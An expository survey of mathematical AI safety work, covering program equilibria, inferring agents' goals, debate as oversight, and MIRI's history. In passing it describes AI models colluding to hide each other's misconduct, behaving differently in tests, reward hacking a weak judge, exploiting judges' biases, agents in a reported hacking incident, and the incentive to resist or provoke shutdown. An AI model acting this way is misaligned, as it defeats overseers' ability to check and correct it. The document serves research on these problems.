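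In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used this exchange to settle what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, a question Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Exchanging the two words turns each program into the other, so it only swaps the players' roles in the match. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Because FairBot is unexploitable, it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

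FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would earn one more point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Whether that is an improvement isn't a mathematical question, and people who hope for AI systems that treat the naive decently may prefer FairBot.

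### How long a proof do they need?

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many possible proofs, so it may never stop. Critch replaced it with a version that only considers proofs of at most *k* symbols and defects if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. The programs need not be copies of each other or have the same limit. An AI system later found a gap in the published proof, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026.

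Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean for one specific proof system based on PA. Their proof shows that a sufficient *k* exists but doesn't calculate it. How large *k* must be depends on how long a proof the system needs to check one of its own proofs. They showed that checking a proof of length *l* takes a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in *l* of degree 16. The argument only needs to check proofs that are extremely short compared with *k*, so this bound is enough for very large *k*. But even if those proofs were only log *k* symbols long, (log *k*)<sup>16</sup> is larger than *k* until *k* reaches about 10<sup>29</sup>. The real threshold may be far lower, since Critch expected that in a well-designed system the length of the checking proof would grow only in proportion to *l*.

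The threshold matters because two programs with too small a limit will defect even though both would cooperate if they found a proof. In problem MAIS-01, Levine asks how long the shortest proof of *P* can be, given a proof of □*P* → *P* that is *k* symbols long. He wants a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard proof system, and an explicit limit above which two copies of FairBot cooperate. A newcomer could begin by programming the search in a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit at which two given programs cooperate.

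Blind search would be impractical even with a low threshold, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10<sup>1301</sup> strings of length 1,000. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove in Lean what the programs they study would do, without ever running them. Their Lean code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents.

A limited search can also fail to detect that an opponent will cooperate when that cooperation depends on the opponent's own search failing. Suppose a program defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against FairBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. To confirm this, FairBot has to prove, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it doesn't, FairBot defects against a program that was going to cooperate. Whether two PrudentBots cooperate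 depends on the same kind of question when PrudentBot uses the same limit for both of its searches.

### Running the other program, or guessing

It may be impossible to find any proof, let alone a short one, of what a large neural network will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run the other program instead of proving things about it. The simplest kind cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation.

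The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε = 0.1, each program in the chain has a one in ten chance of ending it, so there are nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, every program before it copies that choice, and both players cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this a little, getting 3 points a tenth of the time and 1 point otherwise, but its average of 1.2 is still less than the 2 points it would get by cooperating.

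With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 1.8 more on average and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They proved that their programs can then sustain any achievable result that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. They also proved that simulation without shared random numbers can't achieve everything that programs like CliqueBot can.

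Simulation seems more practical than proof because it treats the other program as a black box. But it requires a copy of that program, and the three-player scheme also requires control over the program's source of randomness. Companies rarely give competitors their models' weights. A model that can tell a simulation from the real interaction could also behave differently in each.

Language models can take the cruder approach of reading a program and guessing what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the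 code. Current models are much stronger programmers and would probably do better, but reading these short Python programs is very different from reading the weights of another language model.

Logical induction is a theory of how to make such guesses well. Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed it in 2016 for sentences that a reasoner has not yet proved or disproved. As Levine describes it, each sentence has a price that changes daily, like a share that will pay 1 if someone proves the sentence. No trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount at risk should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices. Suppose 7s turn up a tenth of the time in an endless list of digits of π, but the prices of sentences like "the billionth digit of π is 7" average 0.3. A trader could then sell every share and gain 0.2 on each, on average. The prices therefore have to settle near 0.1 until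 a calculation reveals the digit. The same method gives a price to "the other program will cooperate". But the guarantee only rules out unlimited profits, so the prices on any given day may be poor, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

### When cooperation is collusion

People will not always want AI systems to cooperate with each other. Suppose a company has two AI models check each other's work. Each gains a little by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. The models are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet.

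Duclaux and colleagues examined how much such programs would need to know about each other to collude. They used eight simple programs, including FairBot and CupodBot, and gave each one only a probability distribution over which program it was facing. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program also had a level of caution. At 0.8, for example, a program cooperated only if its distribution gave at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity.

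They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. In one version with caution of 0.8, every population ended in defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency. These results assume that the short proofs FairBot may need about failed searches don't exist. If they do exist, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The exact numbers also depend on which eight programs the researchers chose, so they aren't a guide to real models.

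A more general theorem from the same study applies when each player can switch to a program that acts differently without changing what the other player observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. A company could therefore discourage collusion by limiting what its models can learn about each other. This conflicts with making models legible, unless only people have the tools for reading them.

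The theorem also implies that if a model can tell tests from real use, a tester who sees only its behaviour in tests cannot detect changes in its behaviour in real use.

AI agents can already work together without proofs. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Nobody has shown that program equilibria explain this behaviour, and it may have a simpler cause, such as similar training.

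### Two mathematical pictures of an agent

Whether such cooperation is dangerous depends largely on the agents' goals. Levine compares two ways of defining an agent's goals and beliefs. Both start with a world model, which here includes the probabilities of what the agent will observe.

In the first, which comes from economics, the agent is a utility maximiser. It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it were doing this whenever its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

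- it can compare any two lotteries;
- its preferences never go round in a circle;
- tiny changes in the probabilities never cause abrupt reversals;
- mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

There is some reason to expect successful agents to meet these conditions. An agent that prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at first, but less money. But no real agent can do the calculations exactly, because even a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states.

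The second picture comes from neuroscience and treats the agent as an active predictor. Its beliefs are the best approximation it can find within some manageable family. Its goal is also a probability distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent seeks. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the goal gives it. The agent prefers plans for which

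expected surprise − expected information gained

is low. Suppose an animal's goal gives "warm" a probability of 0.99 and "cold" 0.01. Feeling warm then has a surprise of 0.01 and feeling cold 4.6. If the animal will be warm with probability 0.9 in a shelter and 0.2 outside, its expected surprise is about 0.5 in the shelter and 3.7 outside, so it goes into the shelter.

Without the information term, this is the same as maximising a utility equal to the logarithm of the goal's probability. To see what the term changes, suppose an agent has made its last useful decision and can now look at a hidden coin. A utility maximiser whose utility doesn't depend on the coin would give up no expected utility to look. The active predictor would accept up to log 2, or about 0.69, of extra expected surprise to see how the coin landed.

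Neither definition includes a way to find a language model's goal. The training reward is not a reliable guide either, since the agent rewarded for collecting coins learned to move right instead.

### Working out beliefs from choices

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, under some conditions, an agent's behaviour reveals its beliefs about causes. Levine illustrates this with a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. An agent that succeeded no matter how people rewired its surroundings would have to keep track of what causes what.

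The theorem is about a decision whose utility is known. Experimenters change the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable or hiding some information. They tell the agent what they changed and record its choice. If the agent's regret, measured here in expected utility, is at most δ under every such change, then in almost all problems of this kind its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does.

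An example with two medical treatments shows how this works. A hidden variable divides patients into two groups. Treatment *A* can help only the first group and treatment *B* only the second, and the utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Say the agent believes that *A* cures a fraction *a* of the first group and *B* a fraction *b* of the second. The experimenters place each patient in the first group with probability α. The agent chooses *A* when α*a* is greater than (1 − α)*b*, so it switches treatments at

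α = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the switch comes at α = 1/4, then *a* must be three times *b*. The experimenters have learned that the agent believes *A* is three times as effective, without asking it or looking inside it.

A second experiment shows how common the agent thinks the first group is in nature. The experimenters put each patient in the second group with probability *r* and otherwise leave the group to nature. If the agent thinks a patient left to nature is in the first group with probability *p*, then the probability that any given patient is in the first group is (1 − *r*)*p*, and the agent will switch when this equals 1/4. For example, if it switches at *r* = 1/2, then *p* is 1/2. The proof of the theorem repeats this trick until it has recovered the whole causal model.

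Small mistakes by the agent make the answer less precise. Suppose the cure rates are 90% and 30%, and the agent's choices may fall up to 3 percentage points short of the best. When α is between 0.225 and 0.275, the treatments differ by no more than 3 points, so the agent may choose either one. The experimenters could then conclude that *A* is anywhere from 2.6 to 3.4 times as effective as *B*.

We are still far from being able to use the theorem to find out what a language model believes. It assumes that the agent makes near-optimal choices after every possible change, and that its decision doesn't alter the environment, whereas current AI agents edit files and run programs. It also doesn't locate the causal model inside the network. Richens, Everitt and David Abel relaxed some of these assumptions in 2025. They proved that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals with many steps,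 its behaviour is enough to work out how its environment responds to actions. For goals with *n* parts, the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many parts makes it about ten times as precise.

The extraction method in the first theorem also needs unlimited, exact answers about the agent's policy, which may be randomized. In Problem MAIS-02, each query instead returns one action drawn at random from the policy. Every variable has two values, the utility is known and the agent's regret is at most δ. The problem is to find how many queries it takes to determine the causal diagram and all its probabilities to within a given error, and how that number depends on δ.

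If an agent switches from one action to another at an exact point, seven queries, each halving the range, locate that point to within 0.01. If its choices are partly random, measuring the probability of a single action to the same precision can take about 10,000 queries. Levine suggests starting with diagrams of only two variables.

### Why goals and beliefs can't both be recovered

In the treatment example, the experimenters knew that the agent valued every cure equally. Without that knowledge, the switch at 1/4 could also be explained by the agent's values. An agent that believed the two treatments were equally effective, but considered a patient in the first group three times as important as one in the second, would make the same choices.

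The experimenters could separate these two explanations by setting both cure rates themselves, but they would have to assume that the agent believes those rates and chooses rationally. Without such assumptions, many pairs of goals and beliefs fit any behaviour. An agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for achieving it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

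The difference matters for safety. If a delivery drone lands on a motorway, it may have a wrong map or the goal of blocking traffic. A better map would fix the first problem but make the second worse. To tell which problem the drone has, researchers need either evidence from inside the system or a justified assumption about how the system makes decisions.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, which has an ARIA grant, tries to answer these questions within one theory. Kosoy wants guarantees that an agent's regret will be small even though it must learn about its environment as it goes. The environment may include people and other AI systems, so it can be too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully.

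Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to address that difficulty. A hypothesis can leave some probabilities open, and the agent judges each action by its average result under the worst probabilities the hypothesis allows. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a coin's probability of landing heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. A bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 on heads loses 0.1 on average in the worst case, so the agent declines it. The agent also declines the same bet on tails, which loses 0.2 on average in the worst case. An ordinary Bayesian who settled on a probability of 0.55 for heads would take the first bet. The advantage of the cautious rule is that its guarantees can hold even if the agent never learns more about how the coin behaves.

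The programme also needs a way to infer what people want from what they do. Kosoy proposes that a goal explains a program's behaviour better when fewer other policies would achieve it equally well, with a penalty for complicated goals. If only one policy in a million does as well, the behaviour is strong evidence of the goal. Inferring goals from behaviour requires an extra assumption of this kind, but nobody has shown that this one would identify the goals people really have.

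The theory is further from current systems than the causal theorems are. Kosoy has proved guarantees for simple problems, such as choosing repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds, but engineers have no practical way to train a language model that satisfies those guarantees.

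## Can a weaker judge check a stronger machine?

In theory, a judge can check answers far beyond the judge's own ability if two strong AI systems argue over them and the judge makes no mistake at the end. Real judges make mistakes, and in experiments up to late 2026, debate helped human judges modestly and weaker AI judges only some of the time.

Nobody can yet infer a language model's goals from its behaviour, so companies train models largely by rewarding outputs that a person or another model approves of. Once a model produces work that its judge couldn't have produced and can't fully follow, the judge's approval is no longer good evidence that the work is right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

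### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this question precise. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in time that grows at most polynomially with the question's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check that quickly.

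Some true answers seem to have no short evidence, but a judge can ask questions instead. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls, and a friend says they are different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. So 20 correct answers would convince the judge that the colours differ, even though the judge can't see the difference. This kind of exchange is called an interactive proof.

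Adi Shamir proved that a fast judge can check the answer to any question in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But Shamir's method needs the exact code of the procedure that defines a right answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem becomes false when that procedure consults a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, because we can ask people what they think but can't read their code. Two competing provers can get around this obstacle.

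### A debate about prime numbers

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue before a judge. Each system wins exactly what the other loses, so neither can gain within the game by keeping quiet about the other's errors.

Suppose a debater called Alice claims that for every whole number *x* from 1 to 100, there is a prime *y* among the next seven numbers. Checking this directly would mean testing about a hundred numbers. In the debate, her opponent, Bob, picks *x*, Alice answers with *y*, and the judge only checks that *y* is prime and is one of the seven numbers after *x*. The claim is false because none of the numbers from 90 to 96 is prime, so Bob picks 89. Alice's best attempt is 91, which looks prime, but the judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had said the next eight numbers instead of seven, her claim would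 have been true, and she could have answered 89 with 97.

Bob is right, but he wins only because he picked 89, his only winning choice. If he had picked 50, Alice would have answered 53 and won with a false claim.

More rounds make it possible to settle harder questions, as Irving and colleagues set out:

| Help for the judge | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge can see that it is | P |
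| One AI system offers evidence | some evidence *x* convinces the judge | NP |
| A second AI system replies | some *x* convinces the judge whatever the reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| The two systems alternate for many rounds | the first system can convince the judge whatever the second does | PSPACE |

The last row is their main theorem. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judging procedure under which perfect play gives the right answer. One such problem is counting the primes among the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> numbers with at most 100 binary digits. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, so Bob points to that half and Alice splits it again. After about 100 splits, the dispute is over a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to test one number for primality.

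The judge may not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of it the judge must inspect. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, 23 bits are enough, 20 to learn which step Bob means and 3 to check it.

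These theorems assume debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and a judge who always decides the final position correctly. The proposal also relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical matter. With numbers a thousand digits long, for example, Alice could make a false claim about primes in a moment, while Bob might need longer than the age of the universe to find the one choice that refutes it.

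### Limiting the honest debater's work

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes that imbalance for some problems. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

In a debate, Alice writes out a complete argument, Bob claims that one step is faulty, and people judge only that step. The debaters can also question a copy of their opponent that hasn't seen the debate so far, which makes it harder to tailor a false story to earlier answers. This cross-examination comes from *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of OpenAI's research in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts.

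The theorem has three main conditions. A person with enough time must be able to check the whole written argument. The debaters must be able to predict accurately how people would judge each step. When people's judgements vary, small changes in how they judge the steps must not add up to a large change in the conclusion.

One of the paper's examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask many people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

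Under the sensitivity condition, if the probabilities of the individual judgements all shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements required grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step. Theorists often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so the real requirement may be far lower, but nobody could use the procedure as it stands. The researchers also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

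The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything out. A programmer defending a large piece of software this way would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any criticism in advance. The theorem also doesn't cover strong systems that reach correct conclusions when there is no reasonably short argument for them that people could check.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and discussing only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting game. But a false claim can be split so that neither debater knows which part is false.

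Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and no publicly known method can do that fast enough. If he can only guess, his chance of following the false claim through five rounds of splitting is one in 100,000, so an honest Bob nearly always loses even though everyone knows Alice's argument is wrong.

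Beth Barnes described these obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they came up in practice. Cryptography also sets more general limits on what inspection can detect.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the flaw. For example, Bob might give a 90% chance that any particular range is free of factors. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. Alice's reward depends on how wrong the figure is, so Alice can gain very little without knowing where the factor is.

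Their theorem gives separate guarantees for honest and dishonest play. An honest Alice comes out ahead against any Bob if Alice can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable. Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep Alice's average winnings low without much more computing power, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead only to small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

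Bob's extra work is modest only when each claim splits into a few parts. It grows roughly as 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* parts, so ten parts give a factor of about a billion. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and the Bob that achieves it depends on how Alice plays. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice splits a claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses if the objection is correct. If Bob does not object, he picks a part at random and the debate continues on that part.

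Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 entries are false. An entry picked at random from the 66 will be false more than a quarter of the time. If Alice had said only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry could have changed the result, and Bob could have objected.

With three such levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Three hundred runs, each ending in one human judgement, catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

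Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least as many judgements on the same decomposition, up to a constant factor. Nobody knows what other assumption about people would allow a better protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system and no opponent, but its main conditions are also demanding. The whole computation must be fixed in advance, and its result must not change if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, unless those answers have a special algebraic structure.

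Stability is a natural condition for evidence from many studies but an odd one for mathematics. In a proof with a thousand essential steps, one false step ruins the conclusion, so ρ is a thousand. If only one step is false, a random pick has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A formal proof checker is a much better judge of such arguments, if someone can state the claim formally.

### Debates before real judges

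*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. In the basic experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

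A gain of 16 percentage points is substantial, but these judges were still only about 8 points more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and started with higher accuracy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single adviser disagreed with the judges' initial beliefs, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

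Beating a single adviser is a rather easy test, because researchers usually assign the adviser a side, and it is the wrong one half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight, reports earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

When weaker AI models act as judges, the results depend on which models are paired. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic assessed each solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

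In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the objections as testimony and summarise them without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so most of the gain came from a single independent criticism. This differs from the theorems, whose power comes from many rounds. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

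Debate is meant above all for training, where a model has thousands of chances to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge deciding the rewards. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy eventually fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the peak lasted through much more training. Rewarding the model for answers that matched the known solutions gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

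The improvement in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. But the experiment worked only when criticism was limited to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticism and soon won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions, because the judge favoured length.

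### A judge who thinks 91 is prime

The most serious objection to the theory is that a debater trained to win will steer towards the judge's predictable errors, as the critic's success with long texts illustrates. In the prime-number debate, Alice's best reply to 89 was 91. A judge who thinks 91 is prime will give Alice the win, even if the judge would make no other mistake about primes below 100. Random errors are less dangerous because the organisers can ask more people or repeat the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could still work if the judge gives wrong answers to some limited set of questions.

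Rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick: unnecessary length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to bias how people judged the rest of the debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

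The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It may understate the effect a trained debater could have, because training also selects for whatever works and does so over far more attempts. The opponents in these debates didn't respond to the tricks specifically, but a good opponent might learn to expose them.

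Irving and colleagues had expected a threshold of judging ability above which debate would be limited mainly by the debaters' abilities, but they didn't know whether people were above it. The recent experiments don't settle this, but they suggest that organisers should design the judging as carefully as the debate, for example with several judges, word limits and questions narrow enough to check. The theorems still hold, but most of them assume a reliable judge, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

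A debater could also win honestly and still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models a debater with a hidden aim, such as moving the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target. The debater's reward depends only on the verdict on the question, so it could pick whichever of several true arguments best serves that aim.

Finally, the guarantees assume that the debaters are at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by playing differently, and nobody has proved that training a large model reaches one. UK AISI, which funds research on debate, asks whether learning theory could detect when training has failed to reach it. It also asks how to handle the small fraction of answers that would still be wrong at the equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. If that fraction were one in a thousand, about a thousand of every million answers would be wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit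 how much damage any of them could do.

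## Has recruiting mathematicians to safety problems worked before?

Recruiting mathematicians to safety problems has worked on a small scale. The longest attempt, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), led to several theorems about agents and helped bring together a small group of researchers. It didn't lead to a way of aligning powerful AI, and by 2023 MIRI no longer expected anyone to find one in time. Most plans to hire the world's most famous mathematicians never led to an offer.

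### MIRI's mathematical programme

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says it originally aimed to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. A participant in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* remembers the institute's message from about 2012 to 2014 as being that alignment is more of a maths problem than a programming problem.

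MIRI chose mathematics partly for practical reasons. In its 2013 strategy, the institute argued that very few people could do useful research on AI strategy, so such work was hard to buy (MIRI, 2013). Mathematical research could attract academic attention more easily, and the institute already ran workshops on it. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that it published roughly as much technical research that year as in all previous years combined, and that the workshops had identified candidates.

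The choice also reflected a theory, described in MIRI's November 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, that progress moves a question from philosophy to mathematics and then to working software. One of the essay's examples is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that two equally rational players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each knows the other will reason the same way. Patrick LaVictoire and other workshop participants turned most of that idea into mathematics, using Löb's theorem and programs like FairBot.

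The institute later set out its problems in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a formal agenda that includes designing systems that tolerate their makers' errors and finding ways to specify what an AI should value. Nate Soares and co-authors wrote a paper on one such problem, how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) explains why the obvious answers fail.

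Suppose an AI expects 10 units of utility from finishing its task, and the designers must choose how much it gets if someone presses the off button. If they choose 0, the AI gains by preventing the press, and if they choose 20, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by frightening people. A value of 10 should make it indifferent, but it can also encourage gambling. Suppose the AI can take a gamble that yields 20 or 0 with equal probability. If the gamble goes badly, the AI can provoke a press and collect 10 anyway, so the gamble is worth 15 on average, and the AI prefers it to doing the task safely. The mathematics made a vague worry precise and ruled out some simple fixes, but it didn't produce a design that works.

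Many workshop participants did influential work before or after attending. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant at a meeting in Berkeley in November 2017. Christiano co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and Garrabrant led the work on logical induction. A workshop for research interns in July 2018 included Alex Appel, who went on to develop infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy, and Lawrence Chan, who later studied how networks learn group multiplication.

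These lists are weaker evidence of recruitment than they seem, because at least four of the 2017 participants already worked for MIRI and Christiano was at OpenAI. In the 2026 discussion, someone asked whether turning alignment into appealing little maths problems had ever won over a person who would otherwise have ignored the general arguments, or had produced obviously useful work, but nobody replied with a name.

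Some outsiders had doubts from early on. In October 2013, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky met with the institute, along with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky admitted that the three often told each other the institute's strategy was bad, though he didn't really know what it was doing or why (transcript in MIRI, 2013).

### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017 the institute shifted much of its effort to new, more engineering-heavy research, most of which it kept private. It aimed to find foundations for an alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares, then its executive director, as writing that this project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

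The project that failed was the newer one, and work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, though people sometimes cite the failure as the end of the mathematical programme. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which reports the disappointing progress, also announces the published version of Critch's theorem.

MIRI later judged technical research in general largely on whether it could succeed in time. In its 2024 strategy update, it says the field is very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that researchers, including its own, have made little progress compared with what is needed. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away. From 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and public communication, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. By December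 2024, MIRI (2024) was describing alignment research as having gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Soares and Yudkowsky go further and believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

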